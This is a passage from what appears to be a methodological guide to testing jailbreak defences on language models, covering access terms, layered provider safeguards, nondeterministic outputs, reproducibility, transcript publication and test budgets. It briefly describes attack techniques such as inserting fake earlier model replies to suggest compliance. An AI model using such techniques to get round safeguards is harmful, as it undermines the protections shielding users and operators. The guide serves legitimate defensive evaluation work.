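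Message roles can also differ. A service may place the operator's instructions below its own, or reject a conversation if the tester wrote any of the model's earlier replies. Timm and colleagues built their attacks for FAR.AI from 67 techniques, one of which inserts false replies to suggest that the model has already complied. A service that rejected such replies would be open to fewer kinds of attack than one that accepted them.

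Reasoning level is harder still, since developers offer different scales and "medium" from one need not correspond to "medium" from another. Timm and colleagues used several levels:

| Model | Reasoning level |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | High, the highest available |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extra high, the second highest |
| GPT-5.5 | High, the second highest |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium at first, then high for any attack that passed the first stage |

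They argue that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so testing at medium reasoning should have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier targets. They still found no widely effective jailbreak for either model, and conclude that the lower level did not affect the comparison.

This is reasonable for a ranking if more reasoning helps the model resist. It does not always help, since Qwen3-8B, as noted earlier, was more vulnerable in thinking mode. That is one small open-weight model, and large closed ones may behave differently. Still, the first stage would have discarded any attack that worked on Fable 5 only at high reasoning.

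The argument is also less useful for a defence test, which has to measure the size of an effect as well as how the models rank. Testers can run each model at the same level with and without the defence, then repeat part of the test at another level to see whether the effect changes.

### Getting permission to test

Maple and colleagues say MLCommons left closed models out of the first version of its jailbreak benchmark because open-weight models let them control who kept the test prompts, and because the terms of closed services may prohibit adversarial testing. The difference in control is a matter of degree, since unless testers run an open-weight model privately, the company hosting it receives the prompts. MLCommons chose its models from Together AI's hosted catalogue and lost two of them when that catalogue changed.

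The company that runs a closed model is usually the developer whose safeguards are under test. longform.social reports that Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days and offers no exemption, though it does not use the data for training or for purposes unrelated to safety. A developer that keeps the attacks could study them and improve its filters, and a later test with the same attacks would then overstate the service's resistance to new ones. Testers can reduce this problem by holding back some attacks for later tests.

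Some developers give approved security researchers a less restricted service. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says applicants may have to describe their organisation and their planned defensive work, and that approval is not automatic. Approved users may use the access only for internal work, and OpenAI tells them to keep it separate from products that serve customers. They must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use, according to its *Cyber Safety*. A tester of jailbreak defences should therefore ask whether the approval covers the planned attacks, and keep a dated copy of the terms and any written permission.

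Approved access also changes what the tester measures. Davidovich and colleagues' organisation had not enrolled, so their results apply to the stricter service that most customers use. An enrolled team could get different results from the same model and tasks.

Enrolled users don't automatically get the less restricted service either. OpenAI, which now calls the programme Daybreak, says approved users get fewer refusals only if they switch it on for the request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, it says, leaving out one setting restores the standard safeguards. If a tester forgot that setting in one condition, the conditions would differ in the provider's safeguards as well as in whether the defence was present.

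### Comparing bare models or deployed systems

Researchers can compare closed services as customers receive them, or try to isolate the models underneath. Davidovich and colleagues kept Fable 5's fallback because organisations deploy the model that way. Timm and colleagues also tested complete services, noting that hosted models usually have protection beyond their own safety training. Attackers have to get past all of that protection, and an operator considering another defence needs to know how much it would add. Testing without the provider's filters would also penalise developers who put more of their protection outside the model.

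The case for comparing bare models is that results for a whole service are hard to explain and can go out of date when any layer changes. If a prompt defence has little effect on a closed API, a reader cannot tell whether the defence has no effect on the model or a filter has already stopped the attacks. A bare-model test would show whether the defence affects the model, which anyone needs to know before using the defence on another service.

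MLCommons allows for testing models both with and without added safeguards. Maple and colleagues expect models with safeguards to resist jailbreaks better than those without, and to do best when the underlying model is also resistant, but they have not yet tested this.

Outsiders can test most closed models only as part of a complete service. Such tests are a sound basis for advising operators, but a tester should not average their results with those from bare open-weight models and call the average a cross-model effect. A fairer comparison would put an open-weight model behind the filters an operator would normally use. The tester can report the bare open-weight result separately, since it applies to copies that people run without filters.

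### Recording which layer acted

Ideally, a tester measures the ASR in four conditions. These figures are invented:

| | Provider's safeguards off | Provider's safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tester's defence | 40% | 10% |
| With the tester's defence | 12% | 6% |

The defence lowers the attack success rate by 28 percentage points on the bare model and by 4 on the service. On its own, it lets through 12/40, or 30%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the provider's safeguards let through 10/40, or 25%. If the defence and the safeguards worked independently, 40% × 0.30 × 0.25 = 3% of attacks would get past both. The measured rate is 6%, which suggests that they tend to stop the same attacks.

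Any customer can measure the right-hand column, but measuring the left-hand column requires a way to remove the provider's safeguards. Some services let customers turn filters off, as researchers did when testing an output filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Approved access reduces refusals but may not remove them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers, so a tester with access to both could compare them, after confirming with Anthropic that they are otherwise the same. If none of these is possible, the left-hand column should stay empty.

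The effect of an input filter that the tester adds is easier to separate from that of the provider's defences. The filter normally acts first, so its measured effect includes blocking attacks that the provider would have stopped anyway. To avoid this, the tester can record the filter's decisions without blocking anything, and see which attacks both layers catch. This works only for fixed attacks, as an adaptive attack has to be run separately against each combination of layers.

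For every request, the tester should record the model requested, the model that answered, the service, the settings, any special access, the time, and the reason the response ended. Anthropic's API names the policy area behind a refusal, and OpenAI's request logs show the responding model when the company reroutes a request. These records can reveal why a defence seems to work. Suppose a tester adds a warning to the prompt, turns off fallback models and sends the same 100 attacks with and without the warning:

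| Outcome | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's classifier stops the request | 30 | 60 |
| Model refuses | 50 | 32 |
| Attack succeeds | 20 | 8 |

With the warning, the ASR falls by 12 points, but the classifier also stops twice as many requests. Without the warning, 70 attacks reached the model and 20 succeeded. If the classifier had stopped another 30 of those 70 at random, about 11 would still have succeeded, so extra blocking could account for about 9 of the 12 points. To check, the tester can look up what happened to those 20 successful attacks when the warning was added. If the classifier stopped most of the ones that now fail, the warning works mainly by triggering the provider's classifier. It may then cause the classifier to block harmless requests too, and the tester should count those blocks as false refusals caused by the defence.

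## Whether a result can be repeated

Suppose a team reads that a warning in the prompt cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 8%, and wants to check the result. The team could judge the original study's saved responses again, send the same attacks to the same endpoint, or try the warning on an endpoint the original study never used. These checks test different things, so anyone who says that a result "replicated" should say which check it passed.

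### Three levels of repetition

Re-scoring saved responses checks the judge and the arithmetic. This works even when the model is no longer available, but it cannot detect whether the endpoint was faulty when the responses were collected. Re-running the experiment on the same endpoint shows how much of the result came from chance and whether the endpoint has changed since. Running it on a different endpoint tests whether the conclusion holds more widely, since a defence that helps only on one company's installation of a model is of little use to anyone else.

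| | Tester's own hardware | Open weights at a provider | Closed API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score saved responses | Possible if the tester kept them | Possible if the tester kept them | Possible if the tester kept them and may share them |
| Re-run the same endpoint | Possible for as long as the tester keeps the weights, software and hardware | Possible until the provider changes or drops it | Possible until the developer changes or retires it |
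| Reach the same conclusion on a fresh endpoint | Possible on any suitable machine or provider | Possible at another provider or on own hardware | Possible only if another service offers the same model |

If both teams use 100 attacks per condition and the second team draws new ones, chance alone could move its measured effect from the first team's 12 points to anywhere between about −1 and 25. An effect of 5 points would therefore not contradict the first team's result, but it would not strongly support it either.

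### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

The same request often produces different responses even at temperature zero, where a model always takes its most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

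A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The batch size varies with the load on the server, which a customer cannot control. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this variation the main reason nearly all endpoints give inconsistent answers.

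These errors are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead and generated the rest of its output from a different text. If the near-tie is between a word that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, the same attack can fail in one run and succeed in the next.

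Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | FP32 (32 bits) |
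|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the first figure, a standard deviation of 9.15 points, as a variation of "up to 9%", which understates the spread. For 12 results to have that standard deviation, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gap was at least six problems out of 30.

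The two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before they answer, were the least stable. Their response lengths also had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 200 for the other two models. In an attack test, an extra 9,000 tokens could take a response past the output limit.

Scores were much steadier on a larger test. On the 500 problems of MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's BF16 responses diverged, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 1 point. Most of the changes either didn't affect the final answer or cancelled out. An ASR based on several hundred attacks should likewise be much more repeatable than the text of any one response.

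With FP32, only 2.2% of those responses diverged, but FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, using 34% less memory than full FP32. When enough compute is available, they recommend sampling several responses at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. Repeated sampling suits defence tests because a real attacker can also try more than once.

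There is less evidence on closed services. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated ordinary prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, reached through OpenAI's API, and 9% for a small Llama model on local hardware. It is plausible that the hosted model varies more, but Nicholson gives a doubtful release date for the Llama model and promises to release the data later. The study also excluded refusals, which a defence tester would most want to know about.

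### Errors that repeat perfectly

Repeating a test on the same set-up can give the same wrong result every time. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared six programs for running models, including vLLM, SGLang and Ollama. They kept the weights, prompts and processor the same, set the temperature to zero, and processed one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 78.5% of the GSM8K mathematics questions correctly on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Each program gave the same score with all twelve random seeds, so repeating the test on Ollama alone would not have revealed the gap.

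The largest gaps came mostly from default settings. Ollama added a marker to the start of a prompt the researchers had already formatted, and it penalised the model for repeating words. Turning off the penalty raised this model's accuracy by about 12 points, and removing the marker raised it by about 7. Other differences came from optimisations that change the order of additions, such as reusing stored calculations from an earlier prompt. These moved some scores by up to 3.5 points, in no consistent direction.

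Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, on two of the models. The DeepSeek model's attack success rate varied by 8.9 points between programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every program. The researchers traced the causes of variation only for the mathematics and science questions, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9 points a tester could remove by correcting the defaults. A team that measured its baseline on one program and its defence on another could still mistake this gap for an effect of the defence.

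### Serving software that gives identical output

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so other people's requests no longer affect the result. It is slower because it cannot choose the fastest way to split up each sum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that responses took 34% longer on average in SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% longer in Thinking Machines Lab's first version. In one check of 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one.

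SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes random draws repeatable at temperatures above zero. A tester can use one seed for the first attempt at each goal and another for the second, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce both. Running each goal once at temperature zero would be just as repeatable, but it would show only one of the responses an attacker might get.

vLLM now has such a mode too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature for certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and warns that it may be slower without giving a figure. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, which activate only part of their weights for each token. SGLang's first version did not support models of that kind.

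Testers should check that the batch-invariant mode works on their own machines. In *Batch-invariance*, a university seminar report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first implementation on several small models, and every model's output still depended on the batch. They did not try the model that vLLM's developers used, and the software has changed since. A simple check is to send a few prompts one at a time, send them again among many others, and compare the outputs.

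Running a model on a different type of processor can still change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system designed to give identical results across processor types as well as batch sizes. Customers of a provider or a closed API benefit from such modes only if the company running the servers turns them on.

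### Drift, outages and retirement

The outputs of hosted models also change for reasons unrelated to rounding. Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Pinning the model version would not have protected a tester, because the faults were in the servers rather than the model.

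Endpoints can also disappear during a study, as Maple and colleagues found when MLCommons lost two of its ten models to changes in Together AI's catalogue. Both had open weights, so somebody could still run them elsewhere. When a developer retires a closed model, outsiders usually lose access to it for good. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

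Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, show how quickly such results become hard to check. They examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences held in 2024:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Also seemed to provide complete code and data | 18 |
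| Could actually be run | 5 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Not reproduced | 3 |

Missing files were the most common obstacle among the 18 studies, and at least four relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. Ten did not give the dated version of the model in their code. One of the five runnable studies had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test 15 times and never got above 56%. They had to choose a dated version of GPT-4 because the original paper had not named one, so nobody can tell whether the gap comes from a different model or from something else.

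Even the partial successes need cautious interpretation. Angermeir and colleagues accepted a published figure if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own repeats. In one study of software vulnerabilities, the precision of a single configuration ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 repeats, so almost any plausible figure would have passed. None of the five studies tested a defence, and all the models were from OpenAI. Still, most of the obstacles (missing files, unnamed versions, retired models) would affect a defence test in the same way.

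### Interleaving the baseline and the defence

Many testers run all the attacks on the undefended model first and those on the defended model later. If the undefended runs happen on Monday and the defended runs on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight becomes part of the measured effect. Interleaving the two conditions throughout the test avoids this.

A good way to compare results with and without a defence is to send each attack twice within a short time, once in each condition, and to choose at random which goes first. If the order were fixed, any effect of going second would apply to only one condition. For example, if the service becomes stricter after a suspicious request and the defended version always goes second, the defence will look better than it is. Sending the two requests close together also means that an outage will remove roughly equal numbers of responses from both conditions,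 provided the defence does not itself cause errors.

An adaptive attack searches for a weakness over many requests, each of which depends on the previous response. The tester can pair whole searches rather than individual requests, running the defended and undefended searches for each goal side by side.

Interleaving fully cancels drift only if the drift changes both success rates by the same amount. Suppose the provider updates its service halfway through a test. The figures are invented, and each pair gives the ASR without and with the tester's defence.

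| What the update does | ASR before the update | ASR after the update | Effect measured if all baseline runs come first | Effect measured if interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers both rates by 10 points (useless defence) | 40%, 40% | 30%, 30% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Halves both rates (useful defence) | 40%, 10% | 20%, 5% | 35 points | 22.5 points |
| Makes the provider's filter react to the defence's wording (useless defence) | 40%, 40% | 40%, 20% | 20 points | 10 points |

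Interleaving gives the right answer in the first row. In the second, the defence had an effect of 30 points before the update and 15 after it. The interleaved figure of 22.5 is a fair average over the test period, but the effect was never actually 22.5 points. The defence stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, both before and after the update, so that share describes it better than the difference in points. In the third row, interleaving halves the error but still shows a 10-point effect for a useless defence.

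The tester can check for such changes by calculating the effect separately for the first and second halves of the run. A large difference may indicate a change, although each half has fewer attacks and so more random error. Repeating an equality test at the end may help find the cause. If the service clearly changed at a known time, the tester should report the results from before and after the change separately.

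### The record to keep

A second team can repeat an experiment only if the first team recorded how it was done. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from major conferences and found 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers with no link to code, only 36% named the program that ran the model. Another 1,778 had working code repositories but did not list the software versions the code needed.

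For a defence test, the record should contain at least the following:

| Record | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| Model requested, dated version, and the model that answered | The same name can later refer to a different model |
| Provider, exact endpoint and any router | Endpoints for one model can behave differently |
| Precision, serving software and hardware, where known | They affect rounding and hidden defaults |
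| Chat template and the full text sent to the model | An extra marker or a misplaced system prompt will show up |
| All settings, including defaults, seeds and output limits | A default penalty can change the result unnoticed |
| Date, time and condition of every request | The team can look for drift |
| Raw responses, including reasoning if the service returns it | The team can judge them again |
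| Error codes, reasons for stopping, and retries | The team can tell a failed call from a failed attack |
| Judge's version, instructions, settings and verdicts | The team can tell a change of judge from a change of model |
| Prices on the dates of the test | The team can compare costs after prices have changed |

A tester who uses a provider or a closed API will not know everything in the table. Writing "unknown" is better than reporting an advertised precision as if it had been measured. Some services return a code, often called a system fingerprint, that changes when the software behind the endpoint changes, and the tester should save this too. If the tester can fix neither the route nor the model version, Pape and colleagues recommend describing the result as time-dependent.

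Good records make it possible to correct a result long after publication. In the dispute over DeepSeek-R1's unreadable reasoning, nostalgebraist could trace the problem to Targon because Jose had logged which provider answered each request.

### Whether to publish the attack transcripts

Re-scoring a test requires the responses, and usually the attacks as well. With the full transcripts, outsiders can find a judge's mistakes or notice that a "successful" attack produced nonsense. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench requires open release from anyone submitting results.

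Publication also gives working attacks to people who want to misuse them. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Developers could also train their models on the published attacks, which would make those attacks less useful for later tests.

MLCommons controls access to its jailbreak benchmark. It published its scoring rules, overall results for each model and pooled results for each kind of attack. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can access this material, along with the responses, human labels and scores. Because published material cannot be taken back, Maple and colleagues assessed each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

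This allows checking without giving the attacks to everyone, but the public has to trust whoever grants access. Maple and colleagues mention one review so far, in which an MLCommons member organisation reviewed the attack code. A reviewer with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing, especially as one of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind and two of the eight models are Google's.

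A tester can also publish a table with one row per request without releasing the attacks. Each row could give an attack number, the condition, the time, the endpoint, the outcome and the judge's score. Readers could then recalculate the defence's effect and look for drift. If each row also included a cryptographic hash of the transcript (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does), an authorised reviewer could confirm that the stored transcripts were the ones used. The reviewer could then label a random sample and publish the judge's error rates.

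Some transcripts don't need this protection. An injection test in which the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase reveals less than a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, although the wording of the injection may still be reusable. With a closed model, the tester can report the attacks to the developer and publish them once the developer has had time to respond. The tester should save the original responses before reporting the attacks, because the test can't be re-run on the same service after the developer fixes the weakness.

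## What an evaluation costs and how to spend the budget

Pairing requests, repeating equality tests and re-judging responses all make an evaluation more expensive, so a tester has to decide which checks are worth paying for. The operator has a separate cost, because most defences make every request more expensive. Attackers also have costs, which a good defence raises. These three costs can differ widely. For example, a $5,000 test might show that a defence adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each request, but that an attacker can beat it for $50.

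### The tester's bill

Services charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for those it writes. The cost of a test is

C = Σ [(I − H) × p_in + H × p_hit + (R + A) × p_out]

For each call, I is the number of input tokens, H is the number of those already in the service's cache, R is the number of reasoning tokens and A is the number of answer tokens. The three p's are the prices per token for new input, cached input and output. The sum covers every call to the model being tested, the judge and any attacking model, each at its own prices. It includes retries and any failed calls that the service charged for.

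Services report token counts that overlap, so it is easy to count the same tokens twice. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, subtracts cached tokens from OpenAI's input total before applying the full price, and does not add reasoning tokens to the output total, which already includes them. If a call returns no token counts, the paper records its cost as unknown rather than zero.

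Agents process far more input than a single exchange suggests, because the program resends the whole conversation at every turn. If an agent starts with 3,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, it will process 75,000 input tokens in total over ten turns. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a physics benchmark, counts only the final round's text as output, so text generated in earlier rounds appears as input. A tester who did the same would underestimate the cost by pricing that earlier text at the lower input rate.

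Suppose a tester runs 200 attack tasks five times each with a defence and five times each without it, for a total of 2,000 calls. If each call has 3,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, the test uses 6 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens. An adaptive attack that makes 100 queries per task with the defence and 100 without it takes 40,000 calls, 20 times as many. The table uses list prices from Anthropic and Mistral AI in autumn 2026.

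| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 2,000 calls | 40,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $140 | $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $56 | $1,120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $28 | $560 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $21 | $420 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $1.86 | $37 |

The Opus 5.5 input price of $4 is inferred from Anthropic's cache prices. Its output price in the table is assumed to be five times that, the same ratio as for the other two Claude models.

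These estimates leave out long reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models typically generated 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question on hard mathematics, science and programming tests. If Sonnet 5 reasoned for 5,000 tokens before each 800-token answer, that would raise the cost of the 2,000 calls from $28 to $128, and of the adaptive attack from $560 to $2,560.

The judge can cost more than the model it judges. If Sonnet 5 judges all 2,000 responses, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 200 for each, the judging costs $10. That is about a third of the cost of testing Sonnet 5 itself, but more than five times the cost of testing Mistral Small 4. A cheaper judge saves money only if it is accurate enough, and the tester has to pay people to label responses to check this.

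Caching and batch discounts can cut the bill considerably. On most Claude models, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, so according to Anthropic caching pays for itself after one reuse. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same in every call, the input for 2,000 calls to Sonnet 5 falls from $12 to about $3. Mythos 5.1 is also half price on Anthropic's rate card for batch processing, where the customer submits many requests together and collects the responses later. Batches suit fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker can make little use of them because it needs each response before it can write the next query.

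### Why the price per token is a poor guide

The cost of an evaluation depends on both a model's list price and how many tokens it uses. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists output prices on 24 September 2026 as far apart as $0.50 per million tokens for Grok-4.1-Fast and $60 for OpenAI's o1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the actual bills for running eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but the same work cost $643 on Gemini and $527 on GPT-5.2 because Gemini generated about six times as many reasoning tokens.

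Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in 55 of 252 comparisons (22%). When they left out the cost of reasoning, 70% of these reversals disappeared. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites a later version of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' paper, in which the share is about one in three of 336 comparisons. They calculate list price as the input price plus the output price, which is a crude measure for work that involves much more reading than writing.

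Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also differ between models. If one model's tokenizer splits the same documents into 30% more tokens than another's, reading them costs 4% more even at a 20% lower price per token. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones it compared, such as Grok-4, so testers should measure the current ratio.

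The price of one open-weight model varies less between providers. In late 2025, Li and colleagues found that most providers charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models. They calculated that choosing a provider for each request would still have cut the cost of one large set of Qwen3-32B requests by 37.8%. They run a routing service, and they did not check whether the cheaper providers' answers were as good. A tester who pins one endpoint gives up any such saving.

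#### Low precision can lengthen reasoning

A provider can generate each token more cheaply by quantizing a model, but the model may then use more tokens. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared quantized and original versions of two Qwen3 models on six reasoning benchmarks. At 4 bits, most methods lengthened the reasoning by 4% to 14% on average, while simple rounding lengthened it by about 43%. At 3 bits, the increase was 19% to 60% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 25% to 292% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

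The 292% overstates the increase on a typical task. It averages six percentages, one of them a 1,051% increase on a set of short programming problems, and the other five average 140%. Each benchmark also had at most 100 questions. But *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) supports the general pattern. It reports 32% longer reasoning with one 3-bit method, and smaller effects on larger models.

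Longer reasoning can cancel the saving. On one benchmark, Lian and colleagues' 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the original took 285, although the 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a separate speed test. A customer who pays by the token would pay about 6% more if a 3-bit endpoint charged 20% less per token but wrote 32% more tokens (0.8 × 1.32 ≈ 1.06).

#### A few calls can dominate the bill

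Even the same request to the same model varies in cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* reports that the number of reasoning tokens differed by a factor of up to 9.7 between repeats. Moon sent 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Fable 5 once each. The median call cost $0.10 and the most expensive cost $1.99, which was 31% of the total bill. A pilot of ten calls could easily miss such a call and lead the tester to budget too little. Any spending limit should apply to whole pairs of defended and undefended requests, so that both conditions have the same number of results if the money runs out early.

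### Renting hardware or paying by the token

Renting a processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) gives Hyperbolic's price for an Nvidia H200 as $3.49 an hour on 21 July 2026. To calculate the cost of running a model, the paper first measures how many tokens per second the model reads and writes on that processor.

*Reasoning Shift* lists Qwen3.5-27B on OpenRouter at $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million output tokens. At those prices the 2,000-call test costs $3.67, about as much as renting the H200 for an hour. The adaptive attack costs $73, about as much as renting it for 21 hours. Renting would be cheaper only if the H200 handled more than about 1,900 calls an hour, generating over 420 tokens a second. To do that, it would have to process many requests at once. The adaptive attack would allow this because its 400 searches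 (200 tasks in two conditions) can run in parallel.

The hourly price doesn't include software setup, failed runs or the extra time that batch-invariant software takes. In *Reasoning Shift*, the main tests cost several hundred dollars through OpenRouter, while other experiments, including exploratory and failed runs, took up to 1,000 hours on rented or owned Nvidia A100 processors. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, those experiments would cost up to $1,000.

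Paying by the token is therefore cheaper and simpler than renting hardware for most tests of text-only attacks. The better reason to rent is control over the weights and settings, which is necessary for gradient attacks, defences that retrain the model and checks against a trusted copy. A sensible compromise is to run the main comparison through pinned providers and rent hardware for a day or two to do the work they cannot support.

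### How many tasks, and how many repeats

A tester needs about 290 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the two conditions use different tasks.

Using the same tasks in both conditions usually takes fewer, because some tasks are easy for the attacker and others hard whether or not the defence is there. The number depends on how often the two outcomes differ:

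| Attack succeeds only without the defence | Attack succeeds only with the defence | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks | 0% | About 75 |
| 15% of tasks | 5% | About 155 |
| 24% of tasks | 14% | About 295 |

All three rows describe a fall of 10 points. In the top row, the defence never helps an attacker, so every difference in outcome is an attack it prevented. In the bottom row, the outcomes with and without the defence are independent, so pairing doesn't reduce the sample size needed. A small pilot can show which row is closest to the tester's own case. The analysis also has to use the pairs, for example with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ.

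Measuring rare successes requires larger samples. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks). To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 attacks without a success. At the prices above, that costs $42 on Sonnet 5, before judging. Writing 3,000 different attack tasks would cost much more, and sending the same 30 tasks 100 times each would not replace them.

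#### Repeats are not new tasks

The uncertainty in an average ASR comes partly from which tasks the tester happened to choose and partly from luck on each run. Write m for the number of tasks and r for the number of runs per task. If the variance is 0.12 between tasks and 0.08 between runs of the same task, then

standard error = √(0.12/m + 0.08/(m × r))

Here are four ways to spend 1,000 calls:

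| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

Running 200 tasks five times each is therefore a poor use of the budget if the aim is a precise average and more tasks are available. With only 100 tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 3.5 points. A tester who treated 100 tasks run ten times as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 1.4 points when the correct figure is 3.6. Moon avoids this mistake by resampling each problem together with all its repeats, so 150 calls on 30 problems still count as 30 problems.

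Repeats are useful for other purposes. They show how the ASR rises with the number of attempts, and whether a 20% average means that attacks succeed one time in five on every task or every time on a fifth of the tasks. They also help when new tasks are expensive. FAR.AI's leaderboard used 180 technical goals that two outside experts each had to review, and each such goal costs far more than another model call. If the tester cares only about a fixed list of goals, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error, so 1,000 calls on 100 tasks would give a standard error of 0.9 points.

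Adding tasks or repeats does not increase the number of models tested, so a tester who already has precise results on four models would usually do better to spend the remaining budget on a fifth.

### Stopping early and choosing the next run

Testers can save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping early, but ordinary significance tests assume that the sample size was fixed in advance. If a tester checks for p < 0.05 at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a useless defence will appear to have an effect about 14% of the time. Requiring p < 0.016 at every check brings this back to 5%. The tester should choose the rule before starting.

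In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use interim results to choose which request to repeat next. They want to count the requests whose success probability is above a cutoff. For each request, a Beta(α, β) distribution describes the tester's initial belief about that probability, and it becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s) after s successes in n runs. The program then picks the request for which another run should most reduce the uncertainty in the count.

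Suppose the cutoff is 50% and the starting belief is flat (α = β = 1). Attacks on request A have failed ten times out of ten, so the chance that its true success rate exceeds 50% is about 0.05%. Attacks on request B have succeeded five times out of ten, so the chance that its true rate exceeds the cutoff is 50%. The tester would learn almost nothing from another run on A, so the program picks B.

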